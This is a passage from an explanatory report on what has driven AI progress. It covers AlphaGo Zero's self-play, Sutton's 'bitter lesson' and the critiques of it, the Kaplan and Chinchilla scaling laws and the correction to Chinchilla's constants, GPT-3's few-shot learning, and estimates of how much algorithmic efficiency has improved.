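Here P is the probability the network gave the move, N counts how often the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and k sets how much to explore. Moves that the network likes get tried early, and they keep getting tried only if they turn out well. The share of visits each move receives makes up a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p. When the game ends with a result z (+1 or −1), gradient descent reduces the loss

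l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the real result, the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters θ small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from, and this cycle continues without anyone having to supply good moves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. That network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

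AlphaGo Zero played on 4 of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, but training it took far more computation than playing. It trained on 29 million games with 1,600 simulations a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that comes to about nine trillion simulations, nearly all of which ran the network. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model.

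In an experiment that directly supports Sutton, Silver and colleagues trained two identical networks, one to imitate human experts and the other through self-play. The network that imitated experts improved faster at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

About three quarters of the Elo gain from the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero was already present in AlphaGo Master, which still used human knowledge. The Lee Sedol version scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Master had the same architecture, learning algorithm and search as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-written features. The remaining quarter may not be due only to removing human knowledge, because by one estimate Zero had about twice Master's training compute.

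The first three quarters came from a mixture of compute and design. Silver and colleagues tested part of the design by training four networks on the same games. Changing to a residual network, a type borrowed from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, added over 600 points. Merging the two networks into one added about another 600. Neither change is specific to Go, so Sutton can count both as general methods, although researchers had to think of them.

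### Speech, vision and the human work inside the winners

Sutton's speech recognition example starts with a competition that DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in what linguists knew about words and sounds. Others used much more computation and relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won and gradually took over research on language. Deep learning later improved on them with less human knowledge and more data. Sutton writes that the winners succeeded once compute was available "and a means was found to put it to good use", which concedes that compute alone was not enough.

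In computer vision, researchers had written programs that looked for edges or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Sutton wrote that the field had discarded these methods and that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a network that can detect an ear in one corner can detect it in any other.

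The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that this "only" hides a lot of human design. People built into the network the fact that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more compute. People also choose the architecture and label the training images. He called leaving out this work "sleight of hand". The networks also still lacked some human abilities, such as perceiving an object's true colour under changing light. One network classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red.

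Brooks is right that human ingenuity went into every winning system, but he treats all of it as the same. Convolution is a single assumption that works for both cats and X-rays, whereas Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns is useless outside chess. Labels specify what is in a picture, but the network still has to learn how to recognize it. A commenter on his post thought Brooks and Sutton were both right. The commenter wrote that learned filters had beaten SIFT, but that it still helps to build in constraints that rule out wrong answers without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not obvious how to find them.

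Brooks also disputed Sutton's mechanism, the falling price of compute. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing and that training already cost more than individuals and even large university departments could afford. The growth in training compute that OpenAI measured, roughly tenfold a year, was too fast for Moore's law to explain, since compute that doubles every two years grows only about sixfold in five. Most of the increase must have come from using more chips, for longer, and from chips better suited to the work. The fall in price that Sutton treated as inevitable therefore played only a minor part after 2012. Willingness to spend mattered more, and Nielsen expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions.

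### What the cases can support

Sutton chose his cases after he knew which approaches had won, and Nielsen offers some that go the other way. Better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. One could object that these aren't AI, but Nielsen suspects that people reserve that term for problems on which human understanding has done badly, which would make the lesson partly true by definition. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. If so, it should apply strongly to everyday reasoning, since most of what people know about that is very hard to express.

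All four cases also had a clear measure of success. Go has exact rules, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time. Speech and vision had recordings and pictures labeled with the right answers. *The Wrong Classroom* (Katherine Bailey, 2019), replying to both Sutton and Brooks, argues that the metric matches the goal in vision and speech, but that "solving intelligence" is too vague a goal for a metric to match. The newsletter Dynamically Typed quoted this argument with approval in *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*. The argument limits how far we can extend the lesson to AGI, though it is not evidence that learning would fail there.

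Going from "hand-built knowledge loses" to "no new general method is needed" is a bigger leap. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that the failure of one design doesn't show that its rival will work, and the same objection applies here. Sutton's list includes no general learning methods that lost, but Go had one before AlphaGo. A program called RLGO listed every possible 3 × 3 pattern of stones and learned by self-play how much each was worth. It contained hardly any human Go knowledge, and it reached only a weak amateur level, below the programs with hand-written features. More compute would probably not have fixed this, because a weighted sum of small patterns can't represent a fight that spans the board.

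Sutton didn't make the jump himself. He objected to building in "how we think we think", and he asked researchers to work on methods that can discover things. Search and learning were insights, and so were the particular forms that won at Go. Someone like Ines, who expects AGI to need another way of learning, can accept his whole history. That history is stronger evidence against trying to write down how people reason about objects or space and put that into a machine. Sutton's advice concerns what to build into a program, and a theory can also help people understand a program they didn't design. So agent foundations can still have a use, even though he names "multiple agents" among the things that people should stop seeking simple ways to think about.

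### Sutton on language models

Many people have cited the essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models are a good example of its lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation and admitted that their skill with language had surprised him. But he also described them as a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a method that relies on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

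Sutton also holds something close to the capability claim. He thinks that gradient descent solves the problems a network has seen, that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to new ones, and that when networks do generalise well, it is because researchers fiddled with them until they did. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at simple sums to solving Olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that nobody knows what such a model has already seen, so it is hard to tell why it gets things right. That is a fair worry about the evidence, but the same answer could be used to dismiss almost any success.

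Patel's main reply was that advocates of language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, but want to start from a model trained on internet text. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge was always possible but had always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that researchers become locked into that approach. The history of Go only partly supports him. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then learned by self-play and beat the best professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, but both were far better than any human player. A language model that was similarly held back by starting from human knowledge could fall short of the best possible design and still be an AGI. This comparison assumes that the model can get feedback as reliable as the result of a Go game, and Sutton's deeper objection is that ordinary conversation provides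 no such feedback. He accepted that mathematics has a goal that does provide it, finding a proof, but thought that a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it and seeing what happens.

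## Scaling-law experiments

Sutton chose his cases with hindsight, but in scaling-law experiments researchers can measure small networks, predict how well a larger one will perform, and then train it to test the prediction. Three studies between 2017 and 2022 supplied the quantitative evidence for scale that Sutton's essay lacked.

### How an experiment works

Researchers use one training recipe to train many networks that differ only in size or amount of training data. They then measure each network's loss on data it was not trained on. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the actual next token, its loss at that point is −log p, and its overall loss is the average over the text. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. An average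 loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e² (about seven) equally likely tokens.

The researchers then fit a curve to the results, usually a power law:

L = kx⁻ᵃ

Here L is the loss, x is the amount of data, network size or compute, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how steeply the loss falls. Multiplying x by ten always lowers L by the same percentage, so the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Anyone can extend the line to predict a larger network's loss, and training that network tests the prediction.

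Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the largest such study until then, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took leading network designs for four tasks, shuffled each training set, and cut samples from it, each about twice as large as the one before. For each sample they searched for the network size that performed best, and they scored all the networks for a task on the same held-out data. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

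| Task | Exponent | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times as much |

Power laws appeared in all four tasks, but language improved by far the most slowly with scale. A reader in 2018 could have accepted all these results and still concluded that scale would never be an affordable way to get good language models.

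Better designs helped less than one might expect. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same scaling exponent when predicting words. For networks that predicted single characters, a newer version of gradient descent lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size but didn't change the exponent. With that exponent, achieving the same 5% reduction through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in architecture often depends on "unreliable epiphany" and recommended more data and compute as a less risky complement.

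This is good evidence that ordinary ideas can be traded for scale at a fixed rate. A conceptual insight in the more demanding sense would presumably make the line steeper. Hestness and colleagues looked for anything that did this and found nothing, though they thought such a discovery would be immensely valuable for language. They tested only a handful of designs, which did not include the transformer, then a few months old.

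### Kaplan's compute law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at OpenAI, turned to transformers and plotted their results against compute itself. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They credit Dario Amodei with guidance "throughout the project", which is firmer evidence of his early bet on compute than the later recollections.

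They estimated compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations per token on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed

L(C) = (C꜀/C)^0.050

The constant C꜀ is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. C꜀ is the compute at which the line would reach a loss of one nat, and it depends on how text is split into tokens. The exponent matters more. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. By this law, the whole 300,000-fold growth in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have reduced the loss by 47%.

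The line held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers, so the network's shape hardly mattered. LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction may depend on something many sentences back. This dependence on architecture counts against the idea that any large enough network will do, since the laws that persuaded people to scale came from experiments on transformers, which somebody had to invent.

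Kaplan and colleagues knew their scaling laws had to fail eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. They also found that their laws for compute and for data contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. This was far beyond their own experiments, but training GPT-3 took about a third of that amount later the same year.

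### Chinchilla and its correction

Kaplan's results implied that a company with ten times more compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more data. Several companies built models this way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

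*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were much too large for their compute budgets. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed a compute budget and varied the model size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a small model lacks capacity and a very large one uses up the budget before it has seen much text. They repeated this for nine budgets and drew a line through the minima, which showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

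They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which researchers normally lower over the course of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all run lengths and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller, and the line bends slightly. So a small detail of the training recipe, like the cosine schedule in *Bag of Tricks*, had led several companies to build models of the wrong size.

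Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and should match the unpredictability of text itself. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited network size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow, while A and B set their initial size.

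Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants in the original Chinchilla formula were wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
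| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original fit's error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead researchers later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published fit even worse. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the analysis with a more precise reading of the chart and also finds that the reported interval was over forty times too narrow.

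The correction left the practical advice unchanged and made the results more consistent. For a model of Chinchilla's scale, the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. But the new fit is not very certain either, since the standard error on B is 1,293.

DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Putting both models into the corrected formula gives

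Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000

The formula therefore predicts a difference of little more than 1%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. (Chinchilla also used a slightly better version of gradient descent, so its different size and extra data may not account for the whole gain.)

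### Why small drops in loss can matter

A 1% difference in loss is compatible with a 7.6-point difference on an exam partly because most of the loss can never be removed. Under Kaplan's law, a million times more compute halves the loss, but under the corrected Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because 1.82 of it is the floor E. Only the remaining 0.16 can shrink. With compute split optimally between model size and data, this excess falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.18. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess, and fifty times removes half.

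Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than loss, and that even a small decrease in that distance might bring a large improvement in quality. But nobody has measured the floor directly. It is estimated from the fit, and correcting the fit moved the estimate by 0.12 nats, most of the distance that supposedly remained between Chinchilla and the floor. Forecasts of how much better language models can become by prediction alone depend heavily on this estimate.

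The other reason is that loss is an average, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following an argument, and a model goes from an even guess between two options on those tokens to being right every time. Its loss on those tokens falls by 0.69 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007, which would hardly show on a graph.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern built an influential argument on this point in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together, and each step lowers the loss a lot. Later it has to learn whether a pronoun should be "he" or "she", or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Mistakes of this kind are rare and involve few letters, so fixing them barely lowers the loss, although readers notice them at once. Gwern thinks most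 of what people call intelligence lies in the last fractions of a bit of loss that separate a model from a human reader.

The argument explains why a slow curve could come with large gains in ability, but it doesn't predict when any particular gain will come. The hard tokens might require ten times more compute or a trillion times more. Gwern conceded this and wrote that the case for learning intelligence by prediction had never quite convinced him in the abstract, but GPT-3 changed his mind.

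### GPT-3 and learning from examples

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was about 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and used much the same design. It also tested whether Kaplan's curve would hold at a larger scale. At GPT-3's compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, Kaplan's law predicts a loss of 1.76 nats. The curve that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 family gives 1.73, according to Gwern. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of models were trained on different text, but scaling had clearly not stalled.

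People were more interested in what GPT-3 could do with a prompt than in its loss. In few-shot learning, a user writes out solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. The test is called one-shot if the prompt has a single example and zero-shot if it has only an instruction. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with no examples and 29.9% with 64, according to a comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues. On a collection of trivia questions, its score rose from 64.3% to 71.2%.

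Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones, and nobody had designed GPT-3 to do this. This was awkward for someone like Ines, who expects AGI to need a new way of learning from few examples. Training a bigger network to predict the next token had produced what looked like learning from few examples.

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. It often scored below systems trained for one task, and the gains looked small for so much money. Gwern recalls that opinion of it improved over the following six months, as people used the model and saw what it wrote.

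He may have overstated how far the loss had fallen, though. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved it, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the GPT-2 figure seems to be in bits and the GPT-3 figure in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If anything this helps his case, since the change in ability came from a smaller change in loss. He also calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss by another 30% or so, and asked what that might bring, given how much a 50% fall had brought. In consistent units, that 30% would be a slightly larger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

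### The scaling hypothesis and a sceptic

Gwern distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have a scalable architecture that suits many kinds of data, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, AGI still requires people to find the right algorithms one by one, roughly like rebuilding a brain module by module, and each algorithm will then work better with more compute. The strong version contradicts what this report calls the capability claim, and the weak version agrees with it.

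He also proposed a mechanism. Early in training, a network memorises sums because that is easier than learning to add. But the internet contains far too many sums to store. With enough data, a part of the network that actually adds predicts better than any table of answers and takes up less room, so training favours it. He expected the same to happen with logic, causes and learning itself. This is plausible for addition because the rule is very short. If a skill has a long rule and few examples, networks could keep memorising for a long time.

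Gwern went beyond the evidence on one point. He thought recurrent networks would probably have worked as well as GPT-3 with more compute, because he saw efficiency as the transformer's main advantage. Kaplan's comparison with LSTMs suggests otherwise, at least for long passages.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who knew these models well, made the most careful sceptical case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps to its minimum, and that a model which predicted all text perfectly would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that models were becoming smarter fast enough for this to matter. If the abilities people associate with AGI emerge only with the last small reduction in loss, loss could follow a clean power law without models ever gaining those abilities.

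He also questioned what few-shot scores measure. A model has to infer which task the user wants and then do it, and larger models are better at both. GPT-3 could not have learned French from a hundred pairs of sentences. Another blogger, janus, had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often repeated the French or printed a blank line instead of attempting a translation. Once the prompt made the request clear, further examples helped little. nostalgebraist added that on most tasks GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller. On this view, small models already had much of the ability that seemed to emerge at GPT-3's scale, and scale had made it easier to elicit.

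This is a strong objection to treating few-shot scores as proof of a new kind of learning, and it gives Ines a way to avoid that conclusion. It is a weaker objection to scale. GPT-3 also did better than smaller models when none of them were given examples, and a system that understands a request without special training is more useful than one that needs engineers for every task.

His forecasts were less careful than his criticism. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and no smarter in kind than GPT-2. He predicted that they would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but remain relatively weak at it, and that "little will come of it". He also thought it very hard to find any ability that appears suddenly as models grow. By November 2021, when he published the draft, he had added a note that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, included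 two tasks where performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters. He also no longer stood by everything he had written. His warning that a score mixes several things has held up well, but his forecast about reasoning has held up worst, since language models have gone on to solve Olympiad mathematics.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote in 2022 and annotated in 2025, lets readers check some of his predictions. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 would probably not start an arms race, but two years later he was listing the organisations that had built their own versions. He had also urged companies to aim for trillions of parameters, an approach that Chinchilla showed to be wasteful, and he accepted the correction. Other predictions are unresolved or have failed. He predicted that large vision models would, without any special research, become hard to fool with tiny changes to an image.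 In his 2025 notes he calls this unproven and says the line of work has been abandoned. He also expected networks to keep learning throughout their use once companies trained them continuously, and he now says that research supports this but nobody does it in practice.

Overall, the direction of Gwern's forecast has held up much better than that of nostalgebraist's. But the strong hypothesis is that scaling one recipe is enough, and the success of models whose recipes kept changing cannot confirm it.

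### What the curves leave out

A fall in average loss doesn't guarantee progress on any particular ability. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, but worse on college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and questions about moral scenarios. On BIG-bench it did worse on 4 of 62 tasks, including mathematical induction and judging logical arguments. These exceptions are few enough that they could be noise, and the reasoning they have in common did not stop later models from improving. In 2022, though, many people might have taken them as evidence of a weakness in reasoning.

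We can learn even less from the measurements about how a model will behave. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 passages from each model for toxicity. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, so Chinchilla's better text prediction made no real difference to toxicity. Omar, who expects scaling to work and worries about goals, would not be surprised. A model with a low loss is good at continuing many kinds of text, including unpleasant kinds, and no scaling curve includes a term for what the model would try to do if given a task.

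All these fits also concern data much like the training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia, where the loss was slightly higher but fell in parallel with the loss on web pages. This suggests that the trends extend to other kinds of prose. But none of the tests involved acting, so they don't settle Sutton's objection that a machine has to learn about the world by acting in it.

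A scaling law also does not carry over from one training recipe to the next. Hestness, Kaplan and Hoffmann each found power laws but drew different conclusions about how data and model size should grow together. The general form has been very robust, but the exponents have changed from study to study. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that they had only two training runs at full scale, and that nearly all their runs used less than one full pass through the data. By their estimate, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. If good text runs out first, companies will have to repeat it or produce more, and the formula was not fitted to either case.

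If someone could derive the scaling laws from first principles, we could better judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for theirs, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes it as unclear why the loss of language models follows a power law. This is a modest point in favour of theorists, because companies spent very large sums on a regularity that kept working, but without an explanation they could not say in advance where it would stop.

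### Compute after training

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 count only training compute. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, against 6N in training. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the time its users had run 4.2 trillion tokens through it, running it would have used as much compute as training it. Developers of a popular model can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller network for longer than the formula recommends. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted this advantage of smaller models, and calculated that a model 0.6 times the optimal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

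Using more compute at inference, when a model is answering, can also improve its answers. AlphaGo Zero already did this by running 1,600 simulations before each move. A language model can do the equivalent by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which Gwern called "inner monologue" in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. In 2022 he wrote that this produced striking gains and that people had surely not seen the end of it, and in a 2025 note he added that they still hadn't. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working for a ten-token answer uses about a hundred times more compute than if it had answered directly, and neither Kaplan's scaling law nor Chinchilla's predicts how much this extra compute improves the answer.

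Developers now combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it solves a problem. Next-token loss measures how well a model imitates text, and a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at predicting what an ordinary person would write, so the natural measure for reinforcement learning is the share of problems solved. That share cannot exceed 100%, which means the curve has to flatten on any fixed set of problems, even if the model would keep improving on harder ones. Results also depend on the choice of problems and the reliability of the reward. A straight-line trend in prediction loss therefore gives little guidance about how much reinforcement learning will improve a model.

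Gwern expected reinforcement learning to benefit from scale as prediction had. In 2022 his main example was Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. He thought a much larger successor might turn such agents from the least reliable part of the field into general tools that anyone could adapt. He later wrote that Google moved Gato's researchers to a ChatGPT competitor, and that work on Gato ended before anyone had trained that successor.

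## Measurements of how much progress came from better algorithms

In a scaling-law experiment the training recipe stays fixed, but recipes kept improving over the past decade. To measure that improvement, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a certain loss or test score, and estimate how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen.

### Effective compute

Suppose a certain score takes 100 units of compute in one year and 25 units two years later. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen fourfold, or doubled each year. A company that still spends 100 units in the later year gets a model that would have cost 400 under the old recipe, so its effective compute is 400:

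effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since the base year

If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and there is no obvious way to divide the fifteen between them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, compute's share of progress is

log g / (log g + log a)

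With g = 5 and a = 3, the share is 59%. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year, so g is fairly well established, and nearly all the disagreement is about a.

### From SAT solvers to language models

MIRI published one of the early studies, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which compiled records of how programs had improved at tasks such as chess, Go, factoring and physics simulation. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI wanted the data for its work on how an intelligence explosion might unfold. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. If these are taken as rates of growth, hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress. The improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over time.

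MIRI expected AGI to need significant breakthroughs, but in 2013 it had limited evidence that algorithms tend to improve in small steps. The research group AI Impacts notes that one of the six domains, a type of optimisation problem, had drawn attention because programs had become so much better at it, and that programs had improved less consistently on other optimisation problems.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner test, run by another team, in another of Grace's domains: SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. The team ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and early-2000s solvers on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

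*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute popular image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell by a factor of 44, while Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing by a factor of 11. The factor of 44 counts all 90 of AlexNet's passes through the training data. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if it had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Even the larger gain averages only 1.7 times a year, whereas OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs of that period grew tenfold a year.

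Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues wanted the same figure for language models. They collected published results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough detail to use, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years went by:

N_eff = N exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

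Here Y is a model's year, Y₀ is the base year, and α′ and β′ are rates of improvement fitted to the data. They tried about 90 versions and kept one that predicted held-out models well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a little under a threefold reduction each year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more than better algorithms.

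Their method assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good algorithms, which is a serious weakness. The organisations with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, and a statistical fit can then attribute gains from one to the other. In a later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts a critic's point that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

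Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that a new idea saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Versions of their model in which the scaling exponents could change fitted the data almost as well, so the historical data were not enough to determine whether this assumption was right or whether ideas had saved a larger fraction at larger scales.

### Looking for the missing ideas

A threefold gain each year compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. If better ideas produced that gain, it should be possible to identify them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them using ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced single components of a modern network with older ones and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters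 and compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Component | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Function applied by each unit | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Way of marking word order | Fixed waves to rotary encoding | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling of numbers between layers | After each step to before it | 1.87 times |
| Version of gradient descent | Plain SGD to AdamW | 1.67 times |
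| Learning-rate schedule | Several common types | Under 5% |

Multiplying the separate gains from these ideas doesn't give their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.55 predicted from the separate estimates. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T. Ablations of single parts therefore tend to exaggerate what each part contributed.

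Together, all the changes tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each token) raised the total to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

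They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. After they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 nats, the loss fell with compute C roughly as follows:

- modern transformer: C^−0.093
- transformer with the older components: C^−0.089
- LSTM: C^−0.067

The small improvements since 2017 barely changed the slope, but the transformer itself made it much steeper. Hestness and colleagues had looked for such a steepening in 2017 and found none among the designs they tested. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9 times at one loss and 29 times at a lower one, and their lines imply about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

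A small network still makes mistakes that any design could fix. As networks grow, more of the remaining errors probably depend on connecting distant words, which Kaplan's team had found LSTMs did poorly. A design that does this well would therefore help more at scale. The other large gain Gundlach and colleagues identified came from following Chinchilla's advice on model size instead of Kaplan's. Kaplan's advice was nearly right for models of the size he had studied, but it became more wasteful as compute budgets grew.

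They estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the total they set out to explain. On a log scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, transformers and Chinchilla's rule, account for 88% of this gain, and transformers alone for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes together would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

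(They calculated the 3.7 from Chinchilla's original, faulty constants. The corrected ones give a little over 2. That would move credit from Chinchilla to the transformer and leave the total unchanged.)

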